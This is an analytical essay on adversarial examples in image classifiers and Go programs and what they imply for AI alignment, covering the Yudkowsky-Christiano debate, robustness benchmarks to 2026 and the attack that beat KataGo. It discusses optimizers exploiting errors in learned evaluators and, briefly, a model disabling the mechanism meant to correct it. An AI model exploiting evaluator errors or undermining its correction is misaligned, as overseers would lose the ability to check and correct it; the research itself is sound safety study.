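Early writers on alignment feared that programmers would leave something out of an AI's values, such as an equivalent of boredom, and that the AI would then fill the universe with copies of a single optimal experience. Davis finds that failure less likely now because trained systems absorb details that nobody wrote down, a point optimists and pessimists can both accept. Image generators, for example, include nostrils when they draw faces. The ImageNet contest results support the same point for classifiers. The analogy is weaker when the inputs are plans, because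 most people can tell whether a picture shows a dog, but people labelling plans may be wrong or disagree.

Image research most strongly supports the claim that errors remain. In undefended networks, attackers found errors near almost every picture, and the concentric spheres classifiers had them despite perfect test scores. A harmful plan gets through only if an error gives it a high score. Image attacks could produce this kind of error too, since they made networks highly confident in a wrong label the attacker had chosen.

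But most of the image errors differ from a labelled picture by no more than a small budget, and researchers know they are errors because the picture's label still applies. Plans have no obvious equivalent of this budget. One commenter on Davis's essay doubted that the boundary between, for example, profitable and unprofitable business plans is smooth enough for any robust classifier to exist, since a tiny change to a plan can change its outcome completely. Another replied that a function from plans to profits still exists. The worry was that a model could approximate this function well on normal plans and still be easy to fool with an artificial one.

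The third step has the least support from the image experiments, because the researchers supplied the search themselves and aimed it at errors. The perturbation budget also kept the picture a dog, which held $V$ fixed, so any rise in the "ostrich" score had to be a rise in $e$. An optimizer without a budget can also raise the score by finding a real ostrich.

Another comment on the same essay gives a separate reason to expect a strong optimizer to move away from typical inputs. Suppose only one in $10^{100}$ random playthroughs of a video game gets past the first difficult opponent. If a model learns from a million random playthroughs, the chance that its training data includes even one success is about $10^{-94}$. A program searching for high scores is heading for exactly the region where the model has no data, so the model's predictions there depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

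Gradient attacks on images reliably found errors, but these attackers could set every pixel. An AI that acts in the world has coarser control, and many of the most finely tuned image errors did not survive printing and photographing. The attacked networks were also frozen. If the engineers retrain the evaluator on each error the search finds, the outcome depends on whether the retraining keeps pace with the search. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether it would.

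### The objection that Goodhart's law has no adversary

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, disputed the third step. He called adversarial examples "undermotivated... and overrated" and argued that the comparison with Goodhart's law is only an aid to intuition. Under Goodhart's law, he argued, the AI selects an input to maximise something and may or may not do badly on it, but nobody is trying to select an input on which it does badly. In his view, both cases involve models doing poorly on some parts of the input space, which researchers already called classification error and distributional shift.

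He also argued that the adversarial problem is too broad to be a useful target. If one classifier is 99% accurate and another, with unrelated errors, is 99.9% accurate, only the first is wrong on about 0.999% of inputs and only the second on about 0.099%. A search for inputs on which they disagree will therefore find an error in the first roughly ten times in eleven. So any better model can be used to attack a worse one, and removing every adversarial example would mean perfect accuracy on every problem.

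John_Maxwell proposed a contest that would measure the alignment problem more directly. An AI program receives labelled samples of an unknown function and guesses where the function is highest. Its penalty is the gap between the true maximum and the value at its guess. Most inputs have negative values, because most random actions by a powerful system would be harmful. The program may abstain for a score of zero. The organisers can add noise to the labels or restrict the guess to a region with few labelled points. Here the usual adversarial example is an odd special case with only two options, one of them chosen by someone who inspected the program's model. He suspected that a wide choice of actions makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, since a program can pick the labelled input with the best recorded result. He conceded that this may not be feasible for a real system, whose best action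 depends on its circumstances.

In the replies, Gurkenglas objected that the disagreement argument also covers errors that are not adversarial examples. For instance, a cat detector that accepts close-ups of the sun as cats is imperfect, but those pictures are nowhere near any likely starting image. John_Maxwell answered that he was using a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that someone can deliberately find to make a classifier err. Charlie Steiner noted that training a program to do well in the contest would take a lot of computation, because each training example requires training a separate model first.

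The objection is right about intent, and it shows that evidence from attackers cannot establish how often an ordinary optimizer will run into errors. But the optimizer may still run into them, because a program that selects only for a high score $s=V+e$ does not favor a high $V$ over a high $e$. Sören Mind's bounded case does not depend on an adversary either.

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, had distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Extreme selection can lead to cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Intervening on the proxy can break its causal link to the goal. Another agent can exploit the proxy for its own purposes. The image attacks most resemble the last, while the alignment argument requires only the first two.

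### Yudkowsky's squiggles and Christiano's reply

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, July 2018) explained Christiano's plan for building AI assistants that would be as capable as unsafe rivals and would only try to help their operators. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the summary as a reasonable account of his views.

The plan starts with a weak assistant that people can supervise. Engineers amplify it by running many copies for a long time on parts of one problem, then train a faster agent with the amplified group as its supervisor. The new agent is more capable than the original assistant but weaker than the group, so the group can check its reasoning at random and penalise any attempt at subversion. The engineers repeat the cycle with the new agent. Zhu lists guarantees about worst-case behaviour among the main open problems, and says they would require networks that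 withstand adversarial inputs, which nobody knew how to build.

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in a comment with a guess at where he and Christiano disagreed. He expected gradient descent to produce a function that mostly does what its designers intended but has "weird squiggles" like the ones that adversarial examples expose. Squiggles are inputs that look typical of the training data but don't get the intended label. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", he wrote, at least in any amount that the universe could supply. He would have given Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars to look for a competitive training method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence", but he did not expect Goodfellow or anyone else to have one by the time people were trying to build an AI with general human-level ability.

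He also argued for his own version of the third step, in which a powerful system subjects itself to optimization because any output that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random output. The system therefore produces the unusual inputs itself, without an attacker.

Christiano said that he did not really know what "squiggles" meant. He thought that if a system starts to meet unusual inputs, engineers can train it on them, and repeat this as the inputs change. His best guess about adversarial examples was that classifying every perturbed version of a natural picture correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought that with a large enough network and enough data, adversarial training "would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations". He asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted to predict the opposite.

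Christiano worried more about a rare failure from which nobody could recover, such as a model disabling the mechanism meant to correct it, since retraining would then be useless. He hoped that a model could avoid such failures without matching human judgement exactly. It could leave a wide margin around anything irreversible, which might be easy to do on all inputs even though fitting every detail of human judgement is hard.

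Another participant doubted that this separation works for an AI doing something as large as helping to prevent a nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe is then part of all its reasoning. Spreading the task over many small decisions helps if the mistakes are independent, but a flaw in the AI's understanding would more likely cause related mistakes.

### Searching repeatedly for a rare failure

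Christiano's plan also contained an answer to the conclusion of the four-step argument. The searcher is itself a trained system, with only an average-case guarantee. Its task is to find an input on which the new agent would behave malignly, if there is one. If the searcher fails 10% of the time, Christiano pointed out, then 10% of the tests fail, which is quite different from the agent failing on 10% of its inputs. The engineers can run the test again. If each search misses an existing bad input with probability $m$, independently of the others, then $k$ searches all miss it with probability

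$$m^k.$$

With $m=0.1$, three searches leave a chance of one in a thousand.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the searcher's failures are independent. Another commenter raised a related problem, that a searcher could perform well on average over many agents and fail on the one that matters. Christiano answered that the engineers would train it on the actual sequence of agents, with about half of its training devoted to checking the current one, so a searcher that failed on the current agent would not have a good average. But a searcher can still fail on the same agent for the same reason every time, as happened with attacks that stalled on defences that masked their gradients.

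Christiano accepted that adversarial training can't find every possible mistake. He wanted to give the adversary searching for them an advantage, so that a bad input, if one exists, is much more likely to turn up in training than in use. The adversary could look inside the model, follow its gradients or set its internal values directly, which nobody can do through ordinary inputs. Or it could be given an easier task, such as finding any input on which the model's internal processing looks remotely suspicious.

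### What would favour each forecast

If Christiano's guess is right, robust accuracy on images, measured with adaptive attacks, should keep rising as networks and training sets grow, and should approach ordinary accuracy at a cost developers can afford. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if robust accuracy levelled off well below ordinary accuracy, or if networks that withstood the standard attacks kept failing against cleverer ones.

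The evidence in mid-2018 was mixed. Larger networks were harder to fool, and the theory of Schmidt and colleagues implied that more data would help, but even Mądry's CIFAR-10 network failed on more than half of the attacked images. Robust accuracy has since risen considerably, though it remains below ordinary accuracy.

Neither forecast is easy to refute. Christiano did not say how much capacity and data would be enough, so his supporters can attribute any plateau to a shortage of them. Yudkowsky's squiggles only have to be findable by a powerful intelligence, so a network that survives every human attack would not refute him. He also spoke of a competitive method, so neither would a robust classifier that is much less accurate on ordinary pictures. For part of the exchange, Christiano's guess concerned perturbations of natural images while Yudkowsky's concerned networks that reproduce human-level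 thinking, so progress on images could support Christiano's forecast without refuting Yudkowsky's.

Davis returned to the two forecasts in 2024 and leaned tentatively towards Christiano, describing his own eyes as inexpert. His evidence was how attacks change images to fool adversarially trained networks. To fool Mądry's MNIST network, an attacker needed changes with an L2 size of up to about 4, and changes that large made sense to a person. The attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

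Davis's main evidence was an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained ImageNet classifiers to resist L2 changes of size 1, 3 or 10 and then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their judgements, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. Human vision was thus also sensitive to the directions that fooled the robust networks. Davis took this as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove adversarial examples. He cautioned that Mądry's networks remained vulnerable to attacks that use second derivatives or no gradients at all.

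Commenters did not accept the step from images to alignment. One thought that adversarial training treats symptoms, by teaching a network to ignore particular features. The same commenter argued that the method needs a model of what the attacker may do and true labels, and that engineers would have neither against a superintelligence. A superintelligence could do almost anything, and asking people to label arbitrary situations would be slow. Gaziv's results also suggest that human judgement has exploitable errors.

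### Vision as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, co-inventor of the multi-resolution ensemble defence, argued in 2024 that adversarial robustness in vision is a small version of the whole alignment problem. In both cases, people try to teach a machine a function that exists only in human brains and nobody can write down. For vision the function maps pictures to their contents, and for alignment it covers values and preferences. Training works very well on average, and Fort expects the remaining failures in both to show up only when someone searches for them.

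Fort described adversarial training as patching errors one at a time, and he did not expect it to scale to larger images and more classes. He thought language models were in a worse position, since users routinely get around their safeguards, while some image classifiers keep part of their accuracy under strong attack. He quoted Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many of the early defences and told safety researchers at a 2024 workshop, "You all have a harder problem. And less time." Fort urged alignment researchers to solve the vision problem first, because it is more constrained and has established benchmarks.

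Fort's own defence later failed under adaptive attack, which if anything illustrates his point about fixed tests and does not count against the analogy. Christiano's 2018 comments support a stronger reply to the analogy. Robust vision requires the machine to agree with people about every picture within the budget, and a mistaken label counts as a failure however little harm it does. Christiano asked only that an assistant never do anything irreversible, and was willing to let it be overcautious everywhere else. By that standard, alignment could be easier than robust vision in one respect, provided that engineers can specify what counts as irreversible and train for it. Vision is easier in another respect, because researchers can attack a network, record the failure and try again, as they have done thousands of times.

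## How far robust accuracy has risen, 2018 to 2026

The one long series of measurements available for checking the two forecasts is robust accuracy on a few standard image datasets. A robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 means that the model classified 75% of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks tried, which could change each color value in an image by up to 8/255 of its range. This figure does not measure accuracy on images that someone has cropped, rotated, drawn on or composed from scratch.

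### Whether attackers need invisible changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (July 2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected that few real attackers would keep to the limits assumed in this research. They counted well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker starts from an image drawn at random from the data distribution and can change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the change to be undetectable, and found no convincing example.

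Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle pattern and hope that it fools the cars' classifier, or could knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

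They backed the argument with an experiment on Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken under the attack rules it was designed for. They let the attacker change only background pixels more than two pixels away from the digit's strokes. The digit stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also fooled the network, and half the time it took six tries or fewer.

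Later research on real attackers mostly supports the objection. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry partners and could not identify any attacker who had used gradients, which they summed up as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on programs that watch network traffic for break-ins, still cites the same group for the lack of any concrete case in that field. Among the reasons it gives are that intruders have no copy of the detector, cannot easily query it, and can often succeed with simple changes made blind. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicised cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks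 on AI systems. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, and in others the attackers were academics and it is unclear who else would bother.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the three papers depend on the same group of researchers, and a victim may never notice a well-made attack. Still, if gradient attacks were common, they would probably have left more evidence.

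Ian Goodfellow co-authored the objection but disagreed with part of it in the paper itself. He noted that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks succeed or fail, and that it may matter for security later. He also disputed the idea that the number of errors is what counts. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and whether they recur across models. The fast gradient sign method, his one-step attack from 2014, reaches only a tiny share of the points around a picture, yet it finds an error nearly every time on an undefended network.

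The small budget also lets testers reuse the original labels, so they can score millions of new inputs without asking anyone what each one depicts. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that solutions to this toy problem would also solve harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues reported that by 2018 this had not happened. The best solutions were trained directly on the measure and did not carry over to other kinds of change.

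*Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the more general reply that errors on altered pictures matter even when there is no attacker. If engineers believe a network has learned to recognise birds, but it has learned a set of pictures that leaves out many obvious birds, they do not understand what they have built. This is the reply that matters for the alignment argument, which has never depended on attackers. Robust accuracy is also only a minimum requirement, because it measures whether a network's answers match people's in the one region where everybody already knows the right answer. Mądry's MNIST network met that requirement but failed on images with a scribbled background.

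### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The public ranking RobustBench was set up to distinguish real progress from overestimated robustness in a field that already had more than 2,000 papers. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that includes modified versions of projected gradient descent and an attack that needs no access to the network's internals. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks.

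RobustBench's organisers accept that attacks tailored to each defence are better, but say that they take too long and cannot be standardised. They instead restrict which networks may enter. This approach can still overestimate robustness. In late 2020 the ranking listed a k-Winners-Take-All network at 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although a tailored attack by Tramèr's team had reduced that defence to 0.16%. Every figure in the ranking is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, though later attacks have barely lowered the figures for plain adversarial training.

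| Network, CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry's network, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2019, trained with extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best entry, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Record of mid-2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top of the ranking in July 2026, an entry from 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

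Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries and by about nine points in the next four years. The RobustBench list that Bunzel took for *VanillaBench* in July 2026 has no CIFAR-10 entry in this category newer than 2024. Someone may have published a higher figure without submitting it, or researchers may have moved on to other problems.

Much of the gain came from extra training data. Two networks in the 2020 ranking shared the same design, WideResNet-70-16, and differed mainly in whether they were trained on additional images. The one trained on additional images had 65.87% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the other, and was also almost six points more accurate on unaltered images. Schmidt's theory had predicted that more data would improve robustness.

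On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, researchers started later because training takes so much computation. In September 2022 *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a robust accuracy of about 47.6%. A month later *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.61%, with 74.36% on unaltered pictures, and called it a new record even though it was lower, which suggests that people kept track of records loosely outside the ranking. The best figure in Bunzel's list is 62.12%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in a study comparing such networks with people, tested one of the strongest on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and found 79.7% accuracy on the originals and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

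Measuring robust accuracy can be slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, timed AutoAttack at 5.4 hours for 1,000 pictures on one large ImageNet network, using one high-end graphics processor. They also argue that robust accuracy measures resistance only within attack rules fixed beforehand, while nobody can foresee every attack a deployed system will meet. Their alternative needs no attack. It compares the outlines in a picture with the places where the network is most sensitive to change, and it ranks pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests about 84% of the time. That makes it useful as a quick first filter, but because it was validated by this agreement, it hasn't yet been shown to measure anything beyond what attack-based tests do.

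### What more computing power would buy

The 73.71% record came from a study that asked why so simple a problem was still unsolved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from generators of differing quality. They then fitted a formula of the kind that developers use to plan the training of language models:

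$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The fitted constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the loss falls as $N$ and $D$ grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. Better synthetic images lower $E$, and the fit accounts for this.

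The formula predicted the loss on two data sets that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record-holders had trained too large a network on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it beat the old record by about one percentage point. With more computation, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

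The paper also predicted that, with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise slowly and level off near 90%, which is roughly its estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available at the time. That is up to a billion times the computation used to train the paper's record network, which took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

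The details of an extrapolation over nine powers of ten are not very reliable. The practical conclusion is safer because it requires only that the curve stay about as flat as it is now. Better algorithms could change the curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues think real progress will have to come from them.

They then looked at the pictures that still fooled their best network, 2,629 out of 10,000. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, each labelled all of them. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions than on the originals. The team called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. By that rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the picture look like a different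 animal or vehicle. The other invalid pictures no longer showed anything clearly.

If people would also correctly label every picture the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the fitted curve levels off. The network's robust accuracy is 79.49% when the invalid pictures are excluded.

The test is valid only if no change within the budget alters the right label. That seems to be false for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set when the attacker works on a network this robust. The estimate is rough because there were only three raters, they belonged to the team whose network they were grading, and they did not face attacks aimed at human vision. The close match between 90% and 90.46% may be partly luck. But even after a generous correction, the network misclassifies about a fifth of the valid pictures, so the invalid ones explain less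 than a third of its errors.

Training on more data does not produce robustness by itself at any great speed. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published vision models, whose training sets ran from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They did not use small computed changes. They laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs, pasted in other objects, added blur and noise, or swapped photographs for drawings of the same thing. The share of originally correct answers that these changes spoiled followed, on average,

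$$55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training pictures}),$$

in percentage points. Going from the smallest training set to the largest thus lowers the failure rate from about 36% to about 23%. Making the model ten times larger was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, though larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

One model trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on over a hundred times as many. A network trained on the geometric patterns themselves coped with new shapes but not with new colours. Six people who tried the hardest patterns got more than 93% right. Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 of the same failure to carry over to new conditions, but with a different kind of change.

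### The price in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel's comparison with networks of the same or similar design, which put the average loss at 3.5 to 17.5 points, answers what adversarial training costs a given network. A company choosing a classifier has a different question, namely what it gives up compared with the best classifier it could have. That gap is larger:

| RobustBench category | Ten most robust networks, average on unaltered pictures | Points behind the best ordinary network |
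|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.65% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 93.80% | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 74.87% | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 77.94% | 13.1 |

Bunzel finds that the gap has narrowed over the years. Part of the remaining gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary networks are often newer designs. For about half of the robust networks, he had to estimate the ordinary accuracy of their design from a related design. Where he had an exact match, the average loss was still 4.0 to 14.0 points, so the loss is not just a product of the estimates. Under the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one has the smallest loss against the best ordinary network, at 4.3 points.

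Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen, and the 2018 paper contains a way to work this out that Goodfellow favoured. Suppose a share $q$ of all inputs are attacked pictures, and that an ordinary network gets every one of those wrong. Let its accuracy on the other pictures be $a_0$, and let the robust network have accuracy $a_1$ on unaltered pictures and $r$ under attack. The robust network makes fewer errors overall once

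$$q>\frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0-a_1+r}.$$

If a standard model fails on every attack, a robust model makes fewer errors overall only when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the best standard model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and the best robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, which puts the threshold at 7.3%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 91.0%, 79.7% and 62.3%, and the threshold is about 15%. A service where one input in seven is an attack has problems that no classifier will solve, and the evidence on real attackers suggests that most services see far fewer. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong wherever one chosen error does far more harm than many random ones.

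In the test set attack, an attacker tries ordinary pictures at random until the network gets one wrong. This takes about 16 attempts on average if the network is wrong on 6.4% of such pictures, and about 200 if it is wrong on 0.5%.

### Certified accuracy

A better attack could lower any of these figures, but not a certified figure, which counts only the pictures that the model provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Randomized smoothing made such proofs possible for ImageNet-sized networks, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in 2019.

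They start with any classifier and replace its answer with a vote. To classify a picture, they add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number, ask the classifier for a label, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and return the most frequent label. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives that winning label to a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

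$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result of the vote. This is the simpler, two-sided form of the theorem, which treats all the losing labels as a single rival.

Readers will recognise the formula that Ford's team used to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. There it was an approximation, since a neural network's boundary is not flat. Here it is a guarantee, because among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p$, the one with a flat boundary is the easiest to overturn. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$, the probability of the winning label can fall at most to

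$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half for as long as $d$ is less than $R$. The proof never looks inside the network, so masked gradients make no difference to it.

If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 could at worst reduce the winning label's probability from 99% to about 91%. With $p=0.6$, the radius would be only 0.13.

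The guaranteed radius depends on $p$, which has to be estimated from a sample of votes. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise would extend the radius, but it also hides the object and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The proof also measures changes by their L2 size, which works poorly for large pictures. The same radius of 1.16 covers L-infinity changes of about 5/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture. On an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 numbers, it covers less than 1/255, while the usual test allows 4/255.

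Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the vote labels correctly and whose own radius is at least that large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% without training anything new. They used two existing models, an image generator to remove the noise from each copy and a classifier to label the result. These figures can't be compared with the 62% under AutoAttack because the budgets differ.

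### Whether robust networks see what people see

A network could have high robust accuracy because it has learned roughly the categories that people use, or because training has made its answers vary little around each photograph. Davis had leaned towards the first explanation because of Gaziv's experiment, in which changes that fooled robust networks also changed what people reported seeing. Bartoldson's deceptive pictures are also evidence for it, because the attack could fool the network only by fooling the viewer.

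Reznik and colleagues ran a harsher test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks and, for each pair, chose two labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They then used an image generator and an evolutionary search to find a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. The search tried variations and kept the best ones, without using gradients. The pictures did not have to stay within a small distance of a photograph.

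Sixty people chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on the pictures where people said they were certain.

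The average score over the four networks had to be 50%, because two networks disagree about each picture and a person who picks one of their labels always agrees with exactly one of them. The individual scores could have differed, but all four were near 50%. If one network's boundaries had matched people's, it would have scored about 86%, as a simulation by Reznik and colleagues confirmed, and the others would have scored below 50%.

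The better evidence comes from 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures showed only eight kinds of object, and some pictures were hard to describe, so the size of the gap may be different for photographs in general.

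The two human experiments are compatible because they searched different ranges of images. Gaziv's team started from real photographs and changed them by a limited amount, and within that limit the robust networks and the human subjects were sensitive to some of the same changes. Reznik and colleagues point out that this can happen when two systems overlap only partly. Their own search covered whatever images the generator could produce, including regions where adversarial training had not taught the networks where to place class boundaries. They suggest that networks trained to model what each kind of object looks like, as image generators are, may do better in such regions, but nobody has yet tested this at ImageNet scale.

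### The two forecasts in 2026

Christiano's guess about perturbed photographs has held up better than the opposite guess would have. He named more capacity and more data as the ingredients of robustness, and those raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 75%. Adaptive attacks have not undone these gains in adversarially trained networks. The fitted curve levels off at about the point where people also start to misread the pictures, as one would expect if the amount of computation were the only obstacle. Yudkowsky had said that no amount of computing power available in the universe would iron out the squiggles. The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations contradicts that claim, if it is taken literally and applied to this small problem, because that much computation is absurd but not impossible.

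Yudkowsky's other claim, that nobody would have a competitive training method without such errors by the time people were trying to build human-level AI, has held so far. Several companies now say they are trying to build it. The best public method still fails on a quarter of attacked pictures, even when they are 32 pixels wide and belong to only ten classes, and it lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points. Both figures are worse on ImageNet. Christiano never said his remedy would come early or with little loss of performance, so this doesn't refute him, but his plan needed a remedy with losses small enough for developers to accept.

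On the broader question, the 2026 human experiment supports Yudkowsky. His squiggles were inputs that a network labels differently from what was intended, and he did not limit them to perturbations within 4/255. An evolutionary search without access to gradients found such inputs for four of the most robust ImageNet networks available, and it rarely needed more than eight attempts for each combination of networks and labels. Christiano would answer that engineers can train on those pictures too, and that he asked only for the absence of irreversible mistakes, which no picture test measures. Both replies are fair, but nobody has yet tested either at scale on images. Training does remove errors within a region that engineers can specify beforehand, though slowly and with trade-offs. Nobody has shown that it does the same for inputs that a search can find outside that region.

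## Tests on Go programs and language models, 2022 to 2026

The image classifiers that attackers fooled were weak compared with the systems developers hope to build. Their errors may come from limited ability, in which case a system that is good enough at its task should not make them. Go allows an unusually clean test of this possibility because Go programs play far better than any person.

### Why KataGo was a hard target

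In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu released as open source in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the probability of each next move and the chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo searches ahead through likely continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches, and at 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players.

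KataGo learned by self-play, playing millions of games against itself and adjusting its network to match the results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go already involves an opponent, so self-play ought to expose and correct any easy exploit. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

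The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they could not read its parameters or compute gradients. KataGo did not change during the attack, and their program could only place stones or pass, like any player. Losing to a stronger Go player would not prove that KataGo had hidden errors, so the attackers looked for a program that beats KataGo but loses to people whom KataGo would beat easily.

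### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

The adversary started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early published version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they switched to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

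The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won because KataGo passed while a few enemy stones still stood in its territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the rules in use gave KataGo no points for that territory. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

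The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, using 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo. The new adversary used a different method, steering the game until KataGo had built a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often corrected the estimate only one move before the capture.

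| KataGo's search per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games, the last two figures are uncertain by more than ten points either way. Search clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most games with about 2,400 times as much search, and at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

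The adversary trained to beat KataGo lost twice to Tony Wang, a Go novice who led the study, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. Those rates are low partly because its search still assumed that the opponent was KataGo.

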